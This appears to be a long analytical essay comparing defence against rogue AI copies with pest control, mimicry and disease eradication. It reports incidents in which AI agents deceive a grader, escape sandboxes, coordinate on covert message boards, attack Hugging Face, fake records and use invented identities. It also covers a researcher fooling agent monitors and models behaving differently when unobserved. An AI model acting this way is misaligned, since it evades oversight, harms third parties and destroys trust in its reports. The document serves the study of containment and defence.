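Some pests adapt within a single lifetime. Rats eat only a little of any unfamiliar food, and a rat that falls ill afterwards will avoid that food, which pest controllers call bait shyness. Pest controllers get round this by using poisons that take several days to work, so the rat does not connect its illness with the bait. They may also put out harmless bait until the rats are used to eating it. Mammals that escape from a trap are often hard to trap again, and the goats of Raoul Island learned to avoid hunters and dogs.

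These animals fall somewhere between mindless pests and intelligent adversaries. They also show that defenders can exploit the way an opponent learns. If defenders shut down each rogue copy as soon as they find it, any copies in contact with it may work out what gave it away. Defenders could instead watch quietly and shut down every known copy at once, which would leave the survivors with less to learn from, but the copies can keep doing damage in the meantime.

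Slow poison works on rats because they connect only events that happen close together in time. A similar delay would be less reliable against an AI, which could read about the tactic and suspect that someone was watching. Pest controllers can also reuse a trap on another island, because a rat that escapes it cannot describe it to the rats there. If copies of an AI were in contact with one another, one copy's encounter with a method might be enough to warn the rest.

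### Natural selection acting on AI

Natural selection can still act on AI systems that plan. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it applies wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. These conditions don't require DNA or even reproduction, since one AI can imitate another. He expects competition to favour AI systems that behave selfishly, meaning they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

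Hendrycks also points out that the number of generations matters more than the time they take. At the pace of Palisade's chain of servers, 27 generations would take about a day. That is fast compared with insects but not with bacteria, so generation time alone doesn't make AI different from the pathogens medicine already deals with.

Critics doubt that selection on AI would work as it does in the wild. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry mentions the more sanguine arguments that he and Simon Friederich had made in *Philosophical Studies*, where they compared AI development to domestication. People decide which systems to copy, much as farmers decide which animals to breed, so selection may favour obedience. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". Their abstract, on the website The Living Library, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction,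 from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes and selfish replication leads to cheating and deception even in very simple systems.

For rogue AI, this disagreement is narrower than it looks. A rogue copy is by definition outside its developer's control, so its further spread belongs to the ecosystem scenario. But its weights still come from a developer who chose what to train and release, and the copy may keep habits from that training. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also agrees with his opponents that the debate focuses too much on whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. Selection can make a population harder to remove even if its members are not very clever.

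Selection works faster when the copies differ more. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. A thousand copies with the same weights and instructions would give selection little to act on. Personality self-replicators could vary much more, because each can edit its own text files.

People disagree about how much such agents could improve by planning their own changes. Some expect an agent to work out which changes would help it operate better and start a copy with them, so that variation would no longer depend on random errors. Others reply that many lineages die out and that an edited copy may well do worse than its parent. The outcome depends partly on whether agents can test an edit before relying on it. If one edit in 100 helps, a lineage that tries edits blindly wastes 99 copies on average for each improvement,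 while one that tests them in private first might waste none.

Selection can act on agents' tactics as well as on the agents themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI may evolve partly through the success of fitter "cultural phenomena", as human societies do. A useful method of hiding could spread among agents with no common ancestor and become more common simply because the agents that use it last longer.

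Selection may also work against a plan. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rogue copies decide to lie low, while the other 100 keep spreading and double every week. After four weeks, there are 1,600 reckless copies, more than the cautious ones. Defenders would probably find the reckless copies first, and removing them would select for copies that are good at hiding, just as a pesticide selects for insects that can survive it.

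### A difference of degree

A weak planner can be hard to tell from an evolving pest. If 1,000 copies of an AI each pick one of 100 known tricks at random, and only one trick gets past a new defence, about ten copies survive and start new copies that use the same trick. Each copy made a plan of sorts, but the population adapted as bacteria adapt to a drug. Defenders could reasonably treat it like a pest, by combining measures and watching for the first failures.

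The important differences between opponents are how far ahead they can look, how quickly they learn and how widely they share what they learn. An opponent can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another.

| Opponent | Foresight | Speed of learning | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria exposed to a drug | None | Many generations | By descent, and sometimes by passing on genes |
| Bait-shy rats | Very little | One bad meal | Mostly none |
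| Ordinary computer worm | None of its own | When its author updates it | To every copy the author can reach |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test | Many steps, against a fixed network | Hours | Not part of the test |
| Full strategic adversary | Includes the defenders' likely responses | Can learn before a measure is in use | To all copies in contact, almost at once |

An adversary's foresight determines whether defenders can expect a new measure to work at first, and whether a step that would leave the adversary worse off will keep it from taking a route. After that, how long the measure lasts depends on how fast the adversary learns compared with the defenders, who can also learn and plan.

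If rogue copies share what they learn, a small trial of a new measure on a live network could warn all of them. Pest managers can try a new trap on one island before buying thousands because the animals on the next island will not learn about it. Defenders against rogue copies would do better to test the measure on an isolated network and then introduce it everywhere at the same time, even though a hidden fault would then affect every network at once.

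## Passing for legitimate activity

A detection method must distinguish rogue copies from ordinary customers, employees and programs, even if no rogue copy has encountered it before. Farmers and vaccine makers face a similar problem, because some weeds look like crops and some bacteria look like human tissue. But these disguises have weaknesses that those of an AI able to plan may lack.

### Mimicry in nature

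Many harmless hoverflies have a wasp's black and yellow markings, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps may avoid these flies too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. The smooth snake, also harmless, looks like a viper and flattens its head when threatened to look even more like one. Valkonen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the potential for evolutionary mismatch in Batesian mimics*, cite a field experiment in which viper-like markings cut the risk from birds of prey to about a third.

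Rice growers in China unintentionally bred barnyard grass to look like rice. They pulled up the grass they could recognise, so the plants that looked most like rice survived to set seed. After many generations of weeding, the young plants held their shoots upright, as rice does. Hand weeding helped the grass as it spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*.

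Meningococcus B, a bacterium that causes meningitis and sepsis, has an outer coat made of a sugar that also covers many human cells, especially in the developing brain. *The Development of a Vaccine Against Meningococcus B Using Reverse Vaccinology* (Masignani, Pizza and Moxon, 2019) describes a study in which 50 healthy adults were injected with this sugar and only three produced antibodies. A vaccine that provoked a strong response might have been worse, because the antibodies could have attacked the patient's own cells or an unborn child's brain. Some scientists thought this fear was exaggerated, but manufacturers would not risk the investment.

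Researchers got past the disguise by looking for parts of the bacterium that human cells don't share. They searched its genome and picked out 600 proteins that were probably near its surface. They managed to make 350 of these and found 28 that caused mice to produce antibodies able to kill the bacterium. The resulting vaccine combines three such proteins with a fragment of the bacterium's outer membrane, and an early estimate put its effectiveness at 83 percent.

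### Where these disguises fail

A disguise may fool one observer and not another. For *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) printed plastic insects that ranged from a plain fly to an exact wasp and fixed them to the lids of small dishes. The dishes with exact wasps held no food, and all the others did. After about ten days, wild great tits were opening every kind of dish with food before the ones with exact wasps, even when the insect on the lid was 75 percent wasp. Praying mantises were much easier to fool, and treated an insect halfway between fly and wasp as warily as a real wasp.

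A disguise can even be harmful when the wrong observer sees it. Valkonen and colleagues interviewed 102 people on Finland's Åland Islands. About a fifth said they would kill vipers but no other snakes, and this group mistook smooth snakes for vipers about two times in three. Overall, the resemblance made a smooth snake 2.3 times as likely to die when it met a person. The snake can't change its markings depending on whether a hawk or a human is approaching.

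Biological disguises also change slowly. In the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio polytes*, some females mimic another butterfly that birds find distasteful. After the distasteful species settled on the Japanese island of Miyako, the share of mimics rose between 1975 and 1989, which is fast for evolution.

Finally, mimicry often loses its value as mimics become common, because a bird that keeps finding edible prey with a warning pattern has less reason to avoid that pattern. Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, compared five islands and found that mimics made up a larger share of the swallowtail females where the distasteful species they resemble was more abundant. The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* extends the rule to deceptive mimicry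 in general.

### A disguise that can change

An AI can hold accounts, write ordinary messages and do paid work. A hoverfly looks like a wasp but has no sting, whereas an AI copy that translates documents for a customer actually does the work, so checking the quality of the translations would not expose it. The customer may never see who controls the copy or what it does with the money.

An AI can also change its disguise as soon as someone doubts it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an example from the UK tests, in which agents created fake profiles. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, with open internet access, was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity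 to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. All this happened within four days, whereas the change in Miyako's butterflies took years.

The attempt still failed. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, then stopped every run within an hour. The invented identities were meant for the maintainer and did nothing to hide the network traffic. So an AI, like a hoverfly, may have to fool several observers who look for different things, but the AI can find out who they are and prepare for each.

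AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs. It could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent can change its story under pressure, but not how often agents would do so in ordinary use.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a company has a million accounts, and rogue copies of an AI hold 100 of them. A test catches 99 percent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 99 hostile accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 102 is correct.

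The result surprises many people because they notice the test's accuracy and overlook how rare the hostile accounts are. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer security in 2000, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test has 1 percent false alarms. The company's case has the same proportions.

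That paper describes an attempt to detect attackers who misuse programs already installed on a computer. It produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected because of the base rate. They still preferred to have analysts sift through the alerts, because a stricter test would miss more real attacks. At 15 minutes each, the company's 10,098 flags would take about 2,500 hours to check, more than a year's work for one person. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a 1 percent false-alarm rate on a busy network can produce thousands of false alarms every day.

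Flags become more reliable if the hostile accounts multiply:

| Hostile accounts in a million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9 percent |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50 percent |

The rule that mimicry loses value as mimics become common therefore carries over to AI, since it depends on the proportion of mimics and not on whether they can think. But a rogue AI that understood the table could decide to stay at 100 accounts, whereas butterflies can't foresee the effect and limit their numbers.

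Doctors deal with false alarms by giving people who test positive a second, different test. If the company had a second test that was just as accurate and independent of the first, both tests would flag about 98 hostile and 100 innocent accounts, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Retesting works well for a virus because the second test can look for something the virus needs, such as its genes. But a rogue copy may have prepared for both tests, and both may flag an innocent customer who works odd hours. If the second test caught only half of the flagged hostile accounts and wrongly confirmed a fifth of the innocent ones, about 50 hostile and 2,000 innocent accounts would remain flagged.

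*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recommends studying false alarms as closely as real attacks. If half of the company's false alarms came from one harmless kind of program, recognising that kind of program would halve the analysts' work. But the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half of a single test's flags to be correct. A negative search is also weak evidence that no well-hidden copy is present, so defenders may not learn much from either a flag or a negative search.

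### Why rings and quarantines lose force

In ring vaccination, health workers find a case and vaccinate the people around it. The method suits smallpox because the rash makes cases easy to recognise, so a small number of vaccinations in the right places can stop an outbreak.

The company could try the same thing by checking the 20 closest contacts of each hostile account. If it knew which 99 accounts were hostile, it would have to check at most 1,980 others. With only the 10,098 flags, it would have to check up to 202,000, a fifth of all its accounts. Checks that broad are no longer targeted, and the company might do better to protect everyone. A planner can also make the checks less useful by choosing contacts that reveal little about where its other copies are.

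Quarantine has a similar problem, because suspending an innocent user's account harms that user. Suspending every flagged account would cut off 101 innocent users for each hostile one. This would be worthwhile only if leaving a hostile account active did more than 101 times as much harm as suspending an innocent one. That could well be true of a copy about to attack a power grid, but probably not of one that sends unwanted advertisements.

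Birds face the same trade-off when they hunt insects that look like wasps. According to the theory that Taylor and colleagues cite, a bird should attack more cautiously when real wasps are more common and when a mistake would do it more harm. For defenders, wrongly suspending a hospital's account is the equivalent of being stung, and a rogue copy could deliberately imitate the users whose suspension would do the most harm.

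Defenders can reduce the harm from each mistake by responding in steps, for example by checking identities first and suspending only the accounts that fail. If a check did only a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful suspension, it would be worthwhile against a hostile account that did about as much harm as one such suspension, provided the check stopped it. This is slower than suspending all the accounts at once, so it suits a slow replicator better than one that doubles every hour.

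### Could hidden copies reach a large scale?

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published an analysis of rogue replication. METR found no decisive barrier to rogue copies multiplying on a large scale, and judged that it would be impractical for authorities to track down hidden clusters of computers. Its staff disagreed about how likely replication on that scale was.

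In 2025 the main reassurance was that AI systems could not do the work. Black and colleagues concluded that year that the five models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that the work would require the ability to complete tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By June 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

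Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR looked at whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected these findings to become much less reassuring within months.

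One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting as an AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors could have read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost at once. Companies can often read their models' reasoning, in which case an agent trying to deceive them has to plan where they can see it.

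The 2026 findings are compatible with the 2024 analysis because the two concern different places. A company can inspect its own machines, read its agents' reasoning and switch everything off, but none of this is possible on a cluster that nobody knows about. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and expects that authorities could do little to stop people from using such a model if its weights were public. If only a few people had the weights, authorities might still prevent further spread. A rogue copy's chances of staying hidden therefore depend a good deal on whether it gets out of the company before anyone investigates.

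### Who is responsible?

Defenders who notice an attack may still not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which current and former US officials, along with policy analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government does not know who did it. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world.

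The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess might rule out the response that was needed.

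Pathogens do not present this problem. Governments may argue about where an outbreak began, but isolation and vaccines work the same way wherever it began, and a virus cannot arrange for someone else to take the blame. An AI that can plan might see that two governments in conflict are less likely to search for it together. Waiting for certainty also gives the AI time to spread. With a doubling time of three days, a rogue population would grow fivefold in the week the players spent without an answer.

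Even identifying the AI model used in an attack might not show whether it acted on its own, because a person could have told it to attack. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point about the AISI incident in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." RAND's players therefore wanted a quick way to find out who owned an attacking agent and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

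The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres was difficult because the players did not know which systems to cut off, whether the government could do it, or how much this would harm society. The exercises show what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but not whether their responses would work.

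### What a disguise costs its wearer

Disguise seems to favour the rogue AI, but it also limits what the AI can do. A copy that has to look like an ordinary customer can't use much more computing power or move money much faster than a real customer would, and it can't contact thousands of strangers a day. If it must look lawful to everyone who might check, it has to behave lawfully most of the time.

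Renting hardware with money from ordinary work can greatly slow a misaligned AI's growth. Suppose a copy rents its hardware for $600 a day and earns $660 a day. It saves $60 a day, so it needs 300 days to save the first month's rent for a second copy. Palisade's simulated population, which broke into other people's machines, doubled in 53 minutes. Stealing computing power is much faster, but defenders can notice the theft. METR's finding that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation is consistent with this.

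The limit is looser if the copy is good at its job. If it earned $1,200 a day, it could pay for a second copy after 30 days. As AI systems become more useful, honest work could support faster growth, and a rogue population might grow large without doing anything that looked unusual.

If copies of a misaligned AI stay few and behave well to avoid discovery, they are largely contained. But a copy could still gather money, access and people's trust, then stop hiding once it had enough to act openly. The constraint also lasts only while someone keeps checking what the copies do.

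Defenders can use the constraint without identifying any copies. For example, a bank could limit how much any new customer can transfer in a day. The limit would apply to a rogue copy even if the bank never suspected it, and most customers would hardly notice. If only 1,000 of a million customers needed to transfer more, the bank could check those 1,000 carefully. A copy could try to get around the limit by opening many accounts, so the bank would also have to make it hard to open accounts in bulk.

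## Copies that coordinate, and copies that fight

A limit on each account is less useful when many copies divide a task so that each stays within the limit. Defenders studying past outbreaks also can't count ten breakouts that copies planned together as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Epidemiologists usually treat outbreaks in separate places as roughly independent once they have allowed for travel between them. Measles in one town does not time its spread to match measles in another. If health officials have contained all 50 previous outbreaks, they have good reason to expect to contain the next. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, puts the chance that the next outbreak escapes at 1 in 52, or about 2 percent. A cold winter or a new strain can make every outbreak worse at once, but officials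 can usually find out about both.

Some living things act together. Many bacteria release signal molecules and change their behaviour once the concentration is high enough, which biologists call quorum sensing. Some pathogens use it to hold back their toxins until they are numerous. Japanese honeybees crowd round a hornet that enters the nest and kill it with their body heat. But the bees cannot agree on a new defence against a beekeeper, whereas copies of an AI could agree on a plan for a particular opponent and replace it the next day.

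### Ten sites

If ten company networks each hold rogue copies under containment, and each network has a 10 percent chance of a breakout in any year, there is one breakout a year on average. If the copies act only together, the average is still one, but each year has a 90 percent chance of no breakouts and a 10 percent chance of ten.

| In one year | Independent sites | Copies that act only together |
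|---|---|---|
| Average number of breakouts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 35 percent | 90 percent |
| Chance of more than three | 1.3 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10 percent |

If the sites were independent, a response team that could handle three breakouts at once would be enough in almost 99 years out of 100, but it would fail every time the copies acted together.

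Years without a breakout are also much weaker evidence of safety when copies coordinate. With a 10 percent annual risk at each of ten independent sites, the chance of five quiet years is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent, so defenders who saw them could conclude that the risk at each site was well below 10 percent. If the copies act only together, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, because five years of watching ten sites gives defenders five independent observations instead of 50. Laplace's rule would then give a 1 in 7 chance that all ten break out next year. Real copies would probably fall between these extremes, since some would lose contact or disagree.

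Identical copies often make the same choice without consulting one another, so cutting off contact between them may not make them independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a pricing game, agents matched one another's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed every direct channel between them. Separated rogue copies might likewise react the same way to a public event, such as news that emergency measures were ending. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more, because their experiences will differ.

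### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly agents can start to act together. OpenAI had meant to keep most of these agents apart. It trained and tested them in sandboxes (closed-off virtual computers) and gave many of them no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI's technical report describes a note that an agent left in Artifactory on May 12, asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly helped by the notes.

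On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names.

The ExploitGym test asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. METR's investigation partly explains how so many agents found the board. Agents stuck on impossible tasks searched Artifactory for a way to cheat, where they saw traces of one another. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the board's roughly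 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would also read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

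On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent discovered how to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, and the total reached roughly 700. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

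This resembles the second column of the table, because one discovery changed what hundreds of agents were doing within hours. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority joined the board. OpenAI also describes some agents that read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left.

The agents on the board were fairly well organised. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents posted words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared work. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers believed the grader would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.

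Coordination also broke down at times. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause and blocked their neighbours' work. METR thinks the agents used the board to achieve things that even a long-running agent could not have managed alone, but found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

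No agent is known to have alerted a human. METR's scan of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm, although OpenAI mentions some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Defenders should not assume that a large conspiracy of copies will produce an informer, even though large human conspiracies often do.

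### What people noticed, and what they missed

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this long before they understood it. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 responders traced an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the board meant.

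Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, which was 68 days after the May 12 note. The next day, the company linked the attack to its agents. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it had improved its monitors with hindsight.

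Outsiders then found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers known as the Nightingale collective had traced OpenAI agents to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that the agents used as another message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, since an agent can use more than one.

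In his timeline of the wiki activity, software developer Simon Willison writes that on June 19 the agents noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, which come last alphabetically. A quorum of bacteria could not do this, because it required predicting what one particular person would do next and arranging messages around that prediction.

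Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* draws on six groups of investigators, who agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* lists separate counts of 18, 23 and at least 10. Reuters describes the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (2026) reports that researchers think this was a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to browse the web while the Hugging Face attackers had escaped from a sandbox. If so, agents with different tasks and restrictions developed the same habit.

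Several things are still unknown. OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used. METR's investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13 and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents under investigation had faked. Nobody has explained why a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training that taught its models to work in teams, but METR did not examine how it arose.

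The agents in this incident were test runs on OpenAI's own systems, not a self-sustaining escaped population. They ran commands on other companies' machines, but they depended on OpenAI to keep the model running. The board could draw in agents that OpenAI had started, but it could not start any itself, so activity dropped sharply after the mass stoppage of July 12. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests on July 19, and by July 25 it had halted all use of the model mainly responsible.

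On July 19, agents running on a different model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders who remove every copy should also look for what the copies left behind, since later agents could use it to continue the work without any contact with the earlier ones.

### When copies have different goals

In the turf-war experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, copies of one model fought each other. Each episode ran three instances on separate machines for four hours. All three had to rewrite the same server software, but each was told to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs and disguised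 malicious code as another instance's work.

In 120 episodes per model, Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 percent of the time, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Some truces came only after one instance had locked out the others. In many of the successful episodes, the instances also apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, which rogue copies would have little reason to do.

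Shared origin therefore does not guarantee shared goals. These instances had identical weights, but only one of them could complete its task. The agents on OpenAI's message board had hundreds of different tasks, yet a single way to fool the grader would have helped them all. Whether copies conflict depends mainly on whether one outcome can satisfy all of them. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they may compete for the same hardware, but if they all have the goal of getting the same factory built, they don't have that conflict because any of them can build it.

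Even copies with a common goal can get in each other's way. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together. Agents running on the older models proposed many conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Most of the newer models avoided conflicts by sharing almost no files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared its work and finished it. The gain from collaboration, which sets the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model, may therefore vary considerably between AI models.

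Defenders could try to confuse the agents with false orders. One agent in the Hugging Face attack hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another posted GO with a six-minute deadline. It might also have obeyed a defender with access to the board who posted STOP. But after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some adopted cryptographic signatures to guard against impersonation, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of July 13. METR found one agent that trusted a signature without checking it, so false orders might still have worked for a while.

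Relying on infighting to contain a rogue population would be risky. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that some models can settle a conflict almost every time, and copies that do fight can wreck systems people depend on before they reach a truce.

### What one captured copy can teach

Copies that make the same choices also share the same weaknesses. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the US maize crop because most of the plants had inherited the same susceptibility. Such uniformity is a danger to farmers, but in rogue copies it would help defenders, because a decoy that fools one copy will probably fool others in a similar situation. Researchers who capture one copy could therefore learn about all of them, much as a plant scientist can test one cloned potato to predict how the rest of the field will respond to a disease.

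Unlike a potato, a captured copy of an AI might behave differently because it is in a laboratory. Anthropic met this problem when it investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found no coordination between agents, although four isolated runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company. The researchers restarted models from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence the models saw. They could put what is effectively the same individual through the same moment many times, which no biologist can do with an animal.

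The reruns showed how misleading one observation can be. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most of them it carried on. Questioning the models was less reliable than rerunning them, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit its actions might have done harm when the researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic also rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did this only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because that was true, Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in the real world.

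Reruns, like repeated searches for a hidden copy, add little unless they are independent. Suppose a copy recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves well whenever it does. If its lapses are random, 100 reruns have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. But if it recognises the laboratory by the same clue each time, all 100 reruns will miss the problem together, just as the ten sites could break out together. Researchers would do better to vary the surroundings between reruns. Ten captured copies that all give the same reassuring answer are likewise hardly better evidence than one, because identical copies may independently arrive at the same lie.

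So the lesson from monocultures partly holds. Whether or not a captured copy is honest, it can reveal what hardware the model needs, which programs and passwords it was using, and which tricks fool it even when it is trying to avoid them. But its behaviour under observation is much weaker evidence of what the free copies intend to do.

Captured plans also go out of date. During the Hugging Face incident, agents set up scripts that could report to the board after the agents had stopped, and one agent set up regular signals whose absence showed that a machine had reset. Rogue copies could use similar signals to notice a capture, then change their passwords and meeting places within minutes. They could not change their weights so easily unless they could retrain themselves or switch to another model. Defenders who capture a copy should therefore act on its plans at once, but can take more time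 to study its weaknesses.

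## Bargaining, threats and human allies

A captured copy of a misaligned AI could offer to cooperate, for example by revealing where other copies are hiding in return for permission to keep running. No pathogen or pest can make such an offer. Officials cannot pay a virus to stay away or deter it with a threat, and announcing a plan to eradicate it will not make it spread faster. An AI might also give people a reason to shelter it, which a virus cannot do, and one shelter could be enough to defeat an eradication campaign.

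### The weakest link

Economist Scott Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* treats eradication as a game between countries. A country eliminates a disease once the immune share of its population reaches the herd immunity threshold, but the world eradicates it only when the country with the lowest share reaches the threshold too. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the result depends on the country that does least.

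The last country with a disease can have less to gain from a costly elimination campaign once its neighbours have succeeded, because fewer infections cross its borders. Suppose elimination would cost that country 10 and benefit it by 6, while the rest of the world would gain 200. The country will not act alone, but the others can easily pay it the missing 4.

Payments from rich countries helped to eradicate smallpox. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) puts international funding for the campaign at about $100 million and the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year. Rich countries paid about a third of the cost of eliminating the disease in developing countries. The United States would have gained even if it had paid the whole international bill, yet the campaign was short of money until the end. The World Health Organization could not force states to contribute because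 it has no power to punish those that ignore its rules.

The weakest link in a disease campaign mostly arises by accident, through poverty, war or poor administration. People sometimes protect a pathogen too, but it cannot recruit them. Klepac and colleagues point out that vaccine refusers make up a growing share of those still susceptible as a campaign nears its end. *So close*, an article on polio, blames radical political groups in several countries for putting their own agenda ahead of children's well-being.

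### Buying shelter

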